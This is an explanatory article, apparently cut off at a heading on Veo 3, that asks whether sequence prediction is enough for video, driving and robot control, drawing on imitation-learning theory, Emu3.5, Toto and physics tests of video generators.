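# Is sequence prediction enough for video, driving and robot control?

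## Sequence prediction and what it would mean for it to be enough

Sequence prediction trains a machine-learning model by hiding part of a recorded sequence, having the model fill it in, and adjusting the model's parameters to bring its next attempt closer to the recording. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are first trained with one version of this method, next-token prediction, in which the hidden part is always the next small piece of text. Engineers have since applied the method to video, logs of human driving and recordings of robots at work.

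The success of language models does not show whether sequence prediction is enough for video, driving or robot control. A word stays in the text exactly as the model wrote it, but a turn of the steering wheel moves a car to a new position among other drivers, and the training recordings may contain nothing like it. People also disagree partly because they use "enough" for claims of very different strength.

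### Two ways of predicting a sequence

The objective of a model is the quantity that training reduces or increases. It is a separate choice from the model's architecture and from its data. Next-token prediction is an objective for sequences of tokens, which in text are word pieces, and it rests on the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of a whole sequence is a product of one-step predictions:

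P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A model that gives a probability for every possible next token therefore gives one for every possible sequence. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that really came next:

loss = −ln P(x₁) − ln P(x₂ | x₁) − … − ln P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

For the sentence "the car stops", with one token per word, a model might give "the" a probability of 0.2 as the opening word, "car" 0.05 after "the", and "stops" 0.1 after "the car". The probability of the sentence is the product, 0.001, and the loss is 1.61 + 3.00 + 2.30 = 6.91. If training raises the probability of "stops" to 0.4, the sentence becomes four times as probable and the loss falls to 5.52.

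Tokens can represent images, sound and actions as well as words. *Next Token Prediction Towards Multimodal Intelligence* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways of turning images and sound into tokens. A common method is quantization, in which an encoder compresses a patch of an image into a list of numbers and replaces the list with an entry from a fixed codebook, which serves as the vocabulary. Quantization can also turn a steering angle into one of a few hundred bins, though some detail is lost in both cases.

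Denoising avoids the codebook. Its training procedure mixes clean data with random noise and has a network work out how to get back. The variant called flow matching has a short recipe, which Lipman, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Flow Matching Guide and Code*, set out in full. Draw some noise x₀, a clean example x₁ from the data, and a number τ between 0 and 1. Mix them as xτ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁. The network v receives the mixture, and its output should equal the straight-line velocity from the noise to the data:

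loss = average of ‖ v(xτ, τ, c) − (x₁ − x₀) ‖²

The c stands for context, such as the preceding video frames or a robot's camera image. As a simple example, the network could generate a single steering angle instead of a video. If the clean value is 4 degrees, the noise is −1 and τ is 1/4, the mixture is 1/4 × 4 + 3/4 × (−1) = 0.25 and the correct velocity is 4 − (−1) = 5. A network that outputs 3 adds a squared error of (5 − 3)² = 4 to the loss. To generate something new, a program starts from noise at τ = 0 and moves it in small steps along the velocities the network outputs, until τ reaches 1.

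Many pairs of noise and data can produce the same mixture, so the mixture alone doesn't determine the clean example behind it. *FlowOpt Policy* (2026) notes in its background on the method that the network's best output is the average velocity over all those pairs. Following these averages turns the noise distribution into the data distribution. This matters when, for example, half the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A network trained to output the average steering angle would steer toward the obstacle, but a flow can end on either side, depending on the noise it starts from.

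Both objectives score a model only on how well its predictions match a recording, with no term for the quality of the film or the safety of the drive. Both therefore count as sequence prediction, provided that the clean data are a missing or future part of a sequence and the context is what came before. Denoising a single photograph would hardly qualify. Latent prediction, in which a model predicts a learned internal representation instead of pixels or tokens, belongs to the same family.

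However, only the cross-entropy version is next-token prediction. It predicts the sequence in order, and its loss is the negative log-probability of the recording. A denoiser is trained to minimize a squared distance and can generate a whole stretch of the sequence at once. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) includes both diffusion (the older form of denoising) and flow matching among its alternatives. The two approaches can be combined. *Diffusion Forcing* (Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues, 2024) gives each token its own noise level, so that one model can generate future tokens from noise without fully noising the past ones. Still, a robot that works well with flow matching is evidence for sequence prediction in the broad sense and provides little evidence about next-token prediction specifically.

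### From prediction to action

During training, a next-token predictor always starts from the true recorded past, which is called teacher forcing. If the recorded text is "the car stops" but the model put most of its probability on "the car flies", the next prediction still starts from "the car stops". When the model is in use, it has no recording to start from, so its own outputs become its inputs. The resulting sequence is called a rollout.

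A low one-step error does not determine how far a rollout will stray from the true sequence. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, calculates the error for a single number that shrinks by a tenth at every step and has fresh noise added. The best possible predictor has a mean squared error of 1 after one step, 4.29 after eight and 5.08 after sixteen, and the error levels off near 5.26. If the number does not shrink, the error is 8 after eight steps and keeps growing. The growth depends on whether the process damps disturbances or carries them forward, not on a fault in training.

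To act, an agent also needs a policy, the rule or model that chooses its next action from what it has observed. The simplest way to learn one from recordings is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to predict the actions that a demonstrator took. The loss can be the same as for next-token prediction, with actions in place of tokens and observations in place of the preceding text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning. The text so far is the observation, the next token is the action, and the environment responds by appending the token to the text. For a robot, the environment's response depends on motors, friction and any objects the gripper has disturbed.

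Behaviour cloning can use different forms of prediction, and the term covers robot policies trained with either of the losses above. According to Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, today's robot policies are usually either transformers that output actions token by token or diffusion and flow models.

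There are two ways to test a policy. An open-loop test replays a recorded drive, compares the policy's steering with the human's at each frame, and then moves on to the next frame of the human's drive, whatever the policy would have done. A closed-loop test puts the policy in charge, so that a bad turn changes what the camera shows next. Lazzati and colleagues computed both kinds of score for their robots, and they state that they use the error on recorded actions only for analysis, never as a stand-in for success at the task. (Robotics papers also write "open-loop" of a robot that carries out several planned actions without looking again, which is a different matter.)

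The distinction also applies to world models, which predict how an environment will change, usually given the agent's actions. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by three increasingly strong requirements. The first is that a model's predictions are plausible, which a convincing video satisfies. The second is that they change in the right way when the action changes. The third is that they improve what an agent does, which only a measured gain in planning, learning or acting can establish.

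### How small errors compound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound on how far apart the two kinds of score can be. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step has a loss between 0 and 1, and the policy departs from the expert's action with probability ε per step while it stays in situations like those the expert met. After the first departure, it may reach a situation that no recording covers. Nothing in its training constrains what it does there, and in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong. The chance of a departure by step t is at most tε. Summing over all T steps shows that a cloned policy's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, a bound that grows with the square of the task's length.

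*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the extra cost is at most uTε for a policy that gets back on course, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert could repair the damage within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to Tε. But ε means different things in the two bounds. In T²ε, it is the policy's error rate in the expert's situations, which an open-loop test can estimate. In uTε, it is the error rate in the situations that the policy gets itself into, which cannot be measured from recordings of the expert alone.

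Lane-keeping shows the size of the difference. In a one-minute drive, a car makes ten steering decisions a second, 600 in all, each with a 0.1% chance of a slip that takes it out of its lane. If the car never returns to its lane, the chance that it is outside the lane at step t is 1 − 0.999ᵗ. The expected number of steps outside the lane is then about 149, a quarter of the drive, for a policy that agrees with the human 99.9% of the time. The bound allows up to 360. If the policy corrects each slip within one step, the expected number is 600 × 0.001 = 0.6. Doubling the drive to two minutes raises the expected number to about 502 without correction and 1.2 with it.

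Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It begins with ordinary behaviour cloning. The cloned policy then takes control, and the expert labels each situation it reaches, including any caused by its mistakes, with the action the expert would have taken there. The new labels join the old data, a new policy trains on the combined set, and the cycle repeats. This is on-policy training because the examples come from situations that the policy's own actions produced, whereas behaviour cloning from a fixed set of recordings is off-policy because someone else produced the situations.

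One test of DAgger used a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off the edge. A simple linear controller learned to steer from a human's demonstrations. Training it on more of the human's laps didn't help, because the laps were all much alike and did not show how to recover from the controller's mistakes. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the kart had stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A player trained to copy the expert would get stuck right up against obstacles, where the expert had never been. Players trained with DAgger learned to get unstuck.

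Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on reading handwritten words letter by letter, a sequence task with no physics. Predicting each letter separately gave 82% accuracy. Adding the previous letter as an input, always using the true letter during training, gave 83.6%, and DAgger gave 85.5%. The gain is smaller than in the games. The researchers point out that the model's earlier outputs make up only a small part of each input here.

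DAgger changes the data but not the objective, so the policy still learns to predict an expert's action. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) fairly describes it as behaviour cloning with an interactive loop for collecting data. The loop takes a lot of work because somebody has to judge the learner's situations repeatedly, and the early rounds may be dangerous for a car or a heavy robot.

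The T²ε bound describes a worst case, and later theoretical results have been both more and less optimistic. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that much of the quadratic growth comes from the choice of loss and from the analysis. They assume that the class of models contains the expert's policy, that the same parameters are used at every step, and that the total reward stays within a fixed range. Under these assumptions, with the logarithmic loss that language models use, the number of demonstrations needed does not depend on the length of the task. In the lane example, longer recordings would have to lead to a lower slip rate. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clones also did not fall further behind the expert as the task grew longer.

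That argument relies heavily on the assumption that the model can match the expert, which Rohatgi and colleagues dropped. A model may fail to match the expert because the demonstrator acted on something that happened earlier while the model receives only the current image, or because a model of limited size has to represent all the text on the internet. They prove that the gap between the trained model and the best available one can then grow in proportion to the length of the sequence, and that no objective that sums per-token losses avoids this. The data contain enough information to avoid it, but Rohatgi and colleagues show that, for a simple class of models, no efficient algorithm can do substantially better under a standard cryptographic assumption.

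Imitation errors can grow even faster when actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves, a smooth, deterministic learned policy can have an error in use that is exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its error on the recordings. The proof uses two systems that look the same in the recordings. Each system's expert stabilises it but would destabilise the other, so a learner that imitates closely risks destabilising the wrong system. Doing nothing would keep either system stable, but the learner would then not be imitating the expert. When the system itself may be unstable, no method that learns from expert recordings alone avoids the exponential growth.

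The same paper lists ways to avoid this problem. If the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, plain behaviour cloning works, even in systems that are unstable without the expert's steering. Richer policies also help. In the paper's simulations, a diffusion policy strayed less than a simple network, and even less when it committed to several actions at a time, a technique called action chunking. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that in suitably stable systems, action chunking keeps the accumulated error within a limit that does not depend on the length of the task.

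Lazzati and colleagues found that this is only part of the explanation. On 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, the observation from ten steps earlier predicted the recorded action better than the current observation did, which suggests that people act with a delay. Policies that chose one action at a time from an observation that old succeeded at least as often as policies that executed whole chunks of actions. So policy design and the choice of demonstrations can limit compounding error without a new objective, but no general theorem guarantees that they will.

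### Four meanings of "enough"

The weakest claim is that the objective can represent any behaviour. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that, by the chain rule, every distribution over sequences has a next-token predictor that reproduces it. Lipman and colleagues give a similar guarantee for flows between any two distributions that have densities. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, goes further and proves that for any function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a dataset from which even a linear next-token predictor learns to approximate it. However, that dataset has to spell out the intermediate steps of the calculation, and a log of steering angles doesn't record the intermediate steps in the driver's reasoning.

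Hardly any experiment could refute this claim, which is a good reason not to rely on it. A tokenizer that discards needed detail, or a context too short to hold the relevant past, would be evidence against a particular system, not the objective. A model that can represent a behaviour may also fail to learn it. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point and the model has to write down the one that ends at a given goal. Teacher forcing shows the model the correct path so far during training, so it can predict every step after the first by looking up the next link. Only the first step requires choosing between paths, and training teaches the model almost nothing about how to make that choice. Two quite different architectures failed on new puzzles of the same kind they had trained on. Training the model to predict several tokens at once, without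 revealing the answer, solved the problem in some settings.

A more practical claim is that sequence prediction is enough as pretraining, meaning that a model that has learned from recordings needs only a modest amount of other training to become good at the task. That training might be on-policy corrections or reinforcement learning, which makes actions followed by higher reward more likely. To test the claim, one can compare two systems that get the same later training, only one of which was pretrained. The result supports the claim if the pretrained system learns faster or ends up better, and counts against it if the advantage vanishes or if nearly all of the ability comes from the later training. A system that reaches the same standard without human recordings would show that the pretraining is unnecessary, but leave open whether it is enough as a start.

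Another claim is that sequence prediction is enough on its own, with no other training signal. Open-loop scores and good-looking samples are weak evidence for this, for the reasons Ross and Bagnell gave. Better evidence would be a system that learned only from recordings and succeeds over long closed-loop runs, in situations that its own actions led to. The clearest evidence against the claim is the pattern from the kart game, where the learner improved greatly with experience of its own mistakes but not with more recordings of the expert. DAgger is harder to classify because its loss is still a prediction loss. But its expert labels the situations that the learner's actions led to, and no fixed set of recordings can supply those labels, so a system that needs them does not support the claim. A system trained on recordings of demonstrators who deliberately went off course and recovered does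 support it, although the choice of recordings contributed to its success. Rules, planners and safety checks that engineers add by hand can also contribute to a system's success, even though they are not training signals.

The strongest claim is that one such objective, scaled up, is enough for general intelligence. In their survey of next-token prediction across media, Chen and colleagues call a single model that both understands and produces every medium an "intriguing goal" on the way there. Separate successes in video, driving and robotics would not establish the claim, even if each came from prediction alone, because they would show only that the same objective can train three specialist models. Better evidence would be a single model that becomes competent in one domain by training in another, keeps improving as data and computing power grow, and needs no new kind of training signal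 for each new task. The claim would be weaker if every domain needed its own corrections or rewards before the model could act reliably. Scale also doesn't directly address the objection that observing an action in a recording is different from choosing it.

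## Emu3.5: next-token prediction on internet video

Video is a natural first place to try the language-model approach outside text. The internet holds a vast amount of it, and a generated frame, like a generated word, stays as the model made it. Emu3.5, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released in October 2025, is probably the strongest openly documented attempt. A single transformer reads and writes sequences that mix pictures with text, and it is trained on them with the same next-token loss as a language model. *Emu3.5* (2025) presents it as a world model. But BAAI also used several other kinds of training, and a separate denoising model supplies most of the motion in its videos.

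### Turning pictures into tokens

Emu3.5's tokenizer is a separate network with 455 million parameters. For each square of 16 by 16 pixels, it picks one of the 131,072 entries in its codebook. This compresses the picture heavily, because an entry's number takes 17 bits (2¹⁷ = 131,072), while the raw square takes 6,144 bits (16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values of 8 bits each). A picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens, which would take up about 2 kilobytes, compared with 786 for the raw pixels.

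A decoder turns the tokens back into a picture. BAAI trained the tokenizer before the transformer, with six losses:

- The reconstruction loss compares the decoded picture with the original.
- The perceptual loss makes the same comparison through the internal features of an image-recognition network.
- The adversarial loss rewards the decoder for fooling a second network, which tries to tell decoded pictures from real ones.
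- The quantization loss pulls the encoder's outputs and the codebook entries toward each other.
- The entropy loss encourages the tokenizer to use the whole codebook.
- The distillation loss pushes the decoder's internal features toward those of SigLIP, a model that other researchers had trained to match pictures with captions.

None of these is next-token prediction, and the perceptual and distillation losses bring in knowledge from other networks. Rajasegaran, Radosavovic and colleagues (2025) raised this concern in *An Empirical Study of Autoregressive Pre-training from Videos*, which describes their Toto family of video models. The usual perceptual loss relies on a network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, so human labels indirectly shape the tokens. For their main models, they chose a tokenizer trained without that loss, although its pictures were less sharp.

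The tokenizer also limits what the transformer can learn, because next-token training can't recover details the tokenizer has lost, such as the characters on a blurred number plate. *Emu3.5* includes a test of how much text remains readable after an image is converted to tokens and back. At 512 by 512 pixels, accuracy was 41.5% overall and 13% for the smallest text. The best rival tokenizer reached 29.3% overall. An optional denoising decoder, working from the same tokens, raised Emu3.5's overall accuracy to 51.1%.

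### One loss for pictures and words

The transformer has 34.1 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 282,926 tokens, 151,854 of them for text and the rest for pictures. Its context, the longest sequence it can process at once, is 32,768 tokens. BAAI started training from the parameters of Qwen3, a language model made by Alibaba, so the transformer had already learned a lot from text.

Pretraining used about 13 trillion tokens. More than half came from 63 million internet videos, which average 6.5 minutes each and total about 790 years. Software cut each video into scenes, then kept the middle frame of each short scene and frames at a fixed interval from longer ones. A speech-recognition model transcribed the soundtrack, and the text was interleaved with the frames in chronological order, like an illustrated document. The remaining data were mostly plain text and captioned images.

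The loss is the cross-entropy from the previous section, but BAAI gave picture tokens half weight so that they wouldn't dominate training. In the first stage, a frame took up to 1,024 tokens, while a speaker says only about ten words between frames.

The procedure kept one keyframe every 3.7 seconds on average, or 0.27 a second. In that time a car at 50 km/h travels about 51 metres, and someone can throw a ball in the air and catch it. The transformer therefore learns what a scene tends to look like a few seconds later, but does not itself predict most of the motion in between. Captioned clips with one frame per second made up another 5 to 8% of the training mix, but even that rate is too low to follow a bouncing ball.

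BAAI tracked the loss on nine validation sets during the first 10 trillion tokens of training. Three sets resembled the training data, three paired public benchmark questions with their correct answers, and three came from later tasks such as illustrated stories and exploring a scene. The loss fell steadily on all nine, which is good evidence that predicting video documents also helps with formats the model hasn't been trained on. But the curves cover one model of one size, so they show that longer training helped but not how the loss depends on the number of parameters. The scores are also open-loop, since the model always predicted from the true preceding tokens.

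### The results and how BAAI judged them

Emu3.5's clearest successes are in still images, where it matched or beat the leading image generators of its time by generating pictures as tokens. On CVTG-2K, which tests pictures containing two to five separate pieces of English text, it got 91% of the words right, against 86% for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and 74% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. On ImgEdit, a set of 737 editing requests graded by GPT-4.1, it scored 4.41 to Gemini's 4.28. Several other margins were smaller, and in Chinese text it came second to Alibaba's Qwen-Image.

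For the tasks closer to video, BAAI asked ChatGPT to compare Emu3.5's output with that of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The table gives the share of comparisons that Emu3.5 won, tied and lost.

| Task | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrated stories | 49.2% | 10.3% | 40.5% |
| Illustrated instructions | 51.5% | 9.5% | 39.0% |
| World exploration | 65.5% | 0.0% | 34.5% |
| Robot manipulation | 67.1% | 2.4% | 30.5% |

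In world exploration, a user describes a place and then moves through it with written instructions. The model generates a new view and a line of text for each instruction. ChatGPT judged the results on criteria such as whether the layout stayed consistent and the path made sense. Emu3.5 had an advantage because BAAI had fine-tuned it on 200,000 examples of this task, taken from walking and driving videos with known camera movements.

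In the robot test, the model received a picture and a task such as folding a shirt. It wrote a series of subtasks and drew the scene as it should look after each one, but it output no motor commands, and the test used no robot. The paper reports 331 test cases, though its breakdown adds up to 311. The cases included 192 synthetic ones and only 10 new photographs of real rooms. ChatGPT judged the results on criteria that included consistency with physical laws, but it had only pictures and text. A plausible drawing of a folded shirt is weak evidence that a gripper could fold it. Under Wang and colleagues' three requirements for world models, the test is evidence of plausible predictions but not of better action. BAAI lists human evaluation and better benchmarks for the story and instruction tasks as future work.

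### What BAAI added

The scores above come from the model after two stages of training beyond pretraining, as do all results in *Emu3.5* unless it says otherwise. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on about 150 billion tokens of examples. This is still next-token prediction, but people and other AI models had selected, labelled and partly generated the data for particular tasks.

The second was reinforcement learning. For each prompt the model produced eight outputs, a set of automatic judges scored them, and training made the better ones more likely. Some judges rated beauty or how well the picture matched the prompt. Others checked whether text was legible or whether a face still belonged to the same person. The average reward rose from about 4.5 to over 7.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, which is a large gain, but the judges that measured it had also guided the training. Because there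 are no matching scores for the pretrained model, it's impossible to tell how much of the final quality came from prediction alone. The results are therefore consistent with next-token prediction being enough as pretraining, but they don't test whether it is enough on its own.

Emu3.5 was slow at generating images one token at a time. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes 4,096 tokens, which took 512 seconds to generate, or 120 with optimised software. BAAI therefore adapted the finished model to generate images by denoising. The adapted model starts with noise in place of all the image's tokens and refines them together over several rounds, but still writes text one token at a time. This cut the time to 22 seconds, or 10 with the optimised software, a gain BAAI describes as about 20-fold. Quality hardly changed. The score on one image-generation benchmark stayed at 0.86, and on another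 it fell from 88.26 to 87.46. The adaptation needed only a short retraining, which suggests that the knowledge from next-token pretraining carries over to another way of generating.

A separate decoder turns the keyframes into continuous video by generating the frames between them. It is a denoising model that BAAI built from Wan2.2, an existing video generator with 5 billion parameters, and trained further on clips of one to five seconds. When a character in an Emu3.5 video walks across a room, the transformer generates a few positions along the way and the decoder generates the movement between them, so the smoothness of the walk is mainly evidence for denoising rather than next-token prediction.

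### Why full video costs so many tokens

BAAI kept so few frames for practical reasons. At 1,024 tokens per frame and 24 frames a second, one second of video takes 24,576 tokens, while a second of speech is only two or three words. At that rate, Emu3.5's context would hold 32 frames, or 1.3 seconds of video. With one keyframe every 3.7 seconds, 32 frames span almost two minutes.

The 790 years of video in the training data contain about 25 billion seconds. Keyframes alone give 25 billion × 0.27 × 1,024, or roughly 7 trillion tokens, about half of the pretraining run. Using all frames would give more than 600 trillion. Longer sequences also require more computation per token, because standard attention compares each token with all the tokens before it. One second of full video requires about 300 million of these comparisons, and ten seconds require 30 billion.

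These figures assume that the tokenizer treats each frame separately. Many video tokenizers also compress across time, as *Accelerating Training of Autoregressive Video Generation Models via Local Optimization* (2026) describes. *Attend Before Attention* introduces AutoGaze, a small module that selects only the patches needed to reconstruct a video within a chosen margin of error. It cuts the number of visual tokens by a factor of 4 to 100, which shows how much of an ordinary token sequence repeats what came before. However, AutoGaze is for models that take video as input, and a model that generates video still has to produce every frame.

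### How fast Toto improved with scale

Toto is a cleaner test of next-token prediction on video than Emu3.5, because its pretraining used no text and did not start from a language model. Rajasegaran and colleagues trained transformers of up to 1.1 billion parameters on about a trillion visual tokens, from a collection that included more than 100,000 hours of video. They kept every fourth frame, at a resolution low enough to encode each frame in 256 tokens, and trained the model on 16 frames at a time.

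In a separate experiment, Rajasegaran and colleagues trained six models of 15 million to 1.9 billion parameters and fitted a curve to the validation loss L as a function of the computation C:

L(C) = 7.32 × C^(−0.0378)

The corresponding exponent for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is −0.048. With ten times the computation, the loss falls by 8.3% on the video curve and 10.5% on the language curve. With a thousand times, it falls by 23% and 28%. The researchers conclude that video models improve with scale, but more slowly than language models. They caution that the two curves are not directly comparable. The loss is an average per token, and a different tokenizer would change both the tokens and the average. An exponent measured with one tokenizer and a few small models does not establish a general scaling law for video.

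Redundancy is probably part of the explanation. The Toto models had a higher loss on the first frame of a clip than on later frames, because much of each frame can be copied from the one before. Most of the training computation therefore goes to easy predictions. Rajasegaran and colleagues argue that a model needs some redundancy to learn from unlabelled video at all, but they expect tokenizers with more compact and meaningful codes to help.

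The researchers also tested Toto on a real robot. They froze a small pretrained model, fed its internal features to a controller, and trained the controller by behaviour cloning on 240 demonstrations of picking up a cube. It succeeded in 10 of 16 trials, compared with 12 of 16 for a controller that used a vision model pretrained for robotics by filling in masked images. Toto did better in simulation, where policies trained with DAgger learned faster from its features. So next-token pretraining on video gives a robot useful visual features, about as good as those from another form of prediction, but the controllers learned to grasp from the demonstrations and the expert's corrections.

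### Drift in long videos

A video model that generates frames one after another has the same problem as the cloned driver in the lane example. Each frame is based on earlier ones, so a misplaced hand or slightly wrong colours can affect the next frame, and over a long clip the picture can drift away from anything in the training data. *The Past Frames the Future* (2026), a survey of memory in such models, notes that long token sequences allow errors to accumulate both within a frame and from frame to frame. Ten seconds of full video at Emu3.5's resolution would take about 246,000 successive predictions.

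Shortening the chain of predictions helps. Emu3.5 needs only about three keyframes for ten seconds of video, and its decoder fills in the frames between them using the next keyframe as a target. Other models denoise one frame or a chunk of several frames at a time.

Two further remedies change the training. With Diffusion Forcing's separate noise levels, a program can mark the frames it has already generated as slightly noisy. The model has learned to rely less on noisy frames, so it is less likely to carry their errors forward. Self Forcing, a method from 2025, has the model generate clips from its own earlier frames during training. The loss then compares whole generated clips with the distribution of real ones.

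Only Self Forcing is on-policy training. Unlike DAgger, it needs no expert, because its loss measures how closely a whole clip resembles real video. This makes correction far easier than for a car, where someone would have to simulate the mistakes or let them happen. Self Forcing also goes beyond predicting a fixed recording, since no recording shows what should follow the model's own faulty frame.

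### Video models in 2026

InfinityStar, which followed Emu3.5, generates 720p video from discrete tokens. On a single graphics processor, its developers measured about one-thirtieth the delay of Wan 2.1, a denoising model with 14 billion parameters. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes InfinityStar alongside models that fill in many masked tokens at once. *SemanTok* (2026) trains the tokenizer's codes to carry the features of a teacher network, so that a next-token model can predict the codes more easily.

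Much of the recent work combines the two objectives. *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (2025) trained a model on 2.4 million hours of video, using a predictor that moves from frame to frame and a flow-matching decoder that generates the content. *Multimodal Latent Language Modeling with Next-Token Diffusion* also generates continuous tokens one after another, each by denoising. These systems still predict in sequence but drop the codebook and its cross-entropy loss.

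It is harder to tell which objective now produces the best video. Arena (2026), a website that ranks models by users' votes, listed 51 text-to-video models on 1 December 2026, after nearly 984,000 votes. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash led with 1,541 points, and the highest-ranked open model, MiniMax H3, had 1,456. The ranking does not include training methods. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* model card, which covers the first version of the leading family, describes the architecture as transformer-based, and transformers can be trained with either objective. *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* reports that xAI disclosed nothing about how it built version 1.0 of Grok Imagine Video, whose version 1.5 shared fifth place.

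A count of training tokens doesn't show that a video model uses next-token prediction, because denoising models can process tokens too. Sand AI, for example, announced in *MAGI-2* (2026) that it had trained a video model of 480 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. Where developers do publish their methods, denoising has the larger role in rendering frames, and even Emu3.5 relies on it for motion. The public record therefore doesn't support the idea that next-token prediction has become the dominant method in video as it did in text, though it doesn't show which method the highest-ranked models use.

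## Video generators tested on physical laws

A realistic clip is weak evidence that a video generator has learned any physics. Learning how things fall, roll and collide helps a model predict what comes next, but on familiar scenes a model can produce much the same clip by imitating a similar video from its training data. Better evidence comes from testing the model on situations missing from that data, or from measuring whether the motion in a generated clip obeys the right equation.

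### Simulated balls inside and outside the training range

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video models from scratch on simulated scenes, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Every video has 32 frames and shows coloured balls on a plain background. Either one ball moves at constant speed, two balls collide head-on without losing energy, or a ball launched sideways falls under gravity. The model receives the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generates the rest.

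The models were denoising transformers with 22.5 to 310 million parameters, and the training sets held 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos. The balls in the videos had radii from 0.7 to 1.5 and speeds from 1 to 4, in the simulator's units. To score a generated video, a program finds each ball by its colour, calculates its speed from frame to frame, and averages the difference from the true speed. The program's error is about 0.010 even on true videos of constant motion, so a model can hardly score better than that.

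Inside the training range, the models came close to this limit. For constant motion, the error fell from 0.022 for the smallest model with the least data to 0.012 for the 310-million-parameter model with the most data. Predictions of collisions and falling balls also improved with scale.

The researchers then tested the models on balls that were smaller, larger, slower or faster than any in training, with speeds up to 6. The 310-million-parameter model's error rose to 0.427, about 36 times its error inside the training range. That is 9% of the speed of a ball moving at 5, but more than half the speed of one moving at 0.8. More training data and larger models did not consistently reduce the error. A medium-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as its training set grew from 30,000 to 3 million videos, and an even larger model, with 456 million parameters, did no better. In the collision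 task, describing the initial state in numbers or words increased the errors outside the training range.

Larger models and more varied training data did help with new combinations of familiar objects. In this experiment, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as a jar, a bar or a standing stick, which fell and knocked into each other. There are 70 ways to choose four kinds from eight, and Kang and colleagues kept ten of them out of training. Ten people then judged whether the generated videos of those ten combinations looked physically wrong. They judged 67% of the largest model's videos wrong when it had trained on only six combinations, 18% when it had trained on 30, and 10% when it had trained on 60. For a model about a fifth of the size, trained on the same 60, they judged 24% wrong.

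Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should add more varied combinations, not just more video. That is plausible, but each combination came with 100,000 videos, so variety and quantity grew together and the experiment cannot fully separate their effects.

### Copying the nearest training case

Further experiments tested the model on speeds missing from the training data. In one, the training balls were either slow (1 to 1.25) or fast (3.75 to 4). When the opening frames showed a ball at medium speed, the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down toward a speed in the training set, although nothing had pushed it. When the researchers narrowed the gap, the model handled most of the missing speeds correctly. In collisions, too, it did well on pairs of speeds that lay between those in the training data and badly on pairs beyond them.

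In another experiment, all the training balls moved at a speed of 2.5 or more, and the test balls were slower. A model trained only on balls moving right made the slow balls move too fast. When the training set also included mirror images, some slow balls moving right suddenly reversed direction. No law of motion allows this, but it would be expected if the model was following the most similar training video, which was sometimes a mirrored one. Kang and colleagues call this reliance on similar examples case-based generalization.

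Which training video counts as closest depends on which attribute the model matches first. The researchers tested this with pairs of attributes. For colour and shape, they trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then gave it opening frames with a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 test cases, the model kept the colour and changed the shape, turning the blue ball into a blue square and the red square into a red ball. Across all the pairs, the model matched colour first, then size, speed and shape. The preference was weaker in some pairs. When the researchers varied speed and size continuously, the model usually kept both and favoured size only slightly, mainly near the extremes.

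This is a poor order for physics, since a ball's speed has a large effect on a collision and its colour has none. Kang and colleagues suggest that the order reflects how many pixels each attribute changes. Recolouring a ball alters nearly all its pixels, while turning it into a square alters only the corners. To test this, they replaced the square with a ring, which differs from a ball in many more pixels. The model then no longer always kept the colour, and turned a red ring sometimes into a red ball and sometimes into a blue ring. The result fits their explanation, but it is only one experiment, and they present the idea as a hypothesis.

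These models were small and had not been trained on real-world video, so the researchers also fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, a model pretrained on internet video, on the constant-motion task. Its error was 0.051 inside the training range and 0.908 outside it, compared with 0.014 and 0.358 for a model trained from scratch. Pretraining did not help here, but Stable Video Diffusion dates from 2023, and internet video looks very little like coloured discs on a blank background.

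### The range of tasks Veo 3 can do

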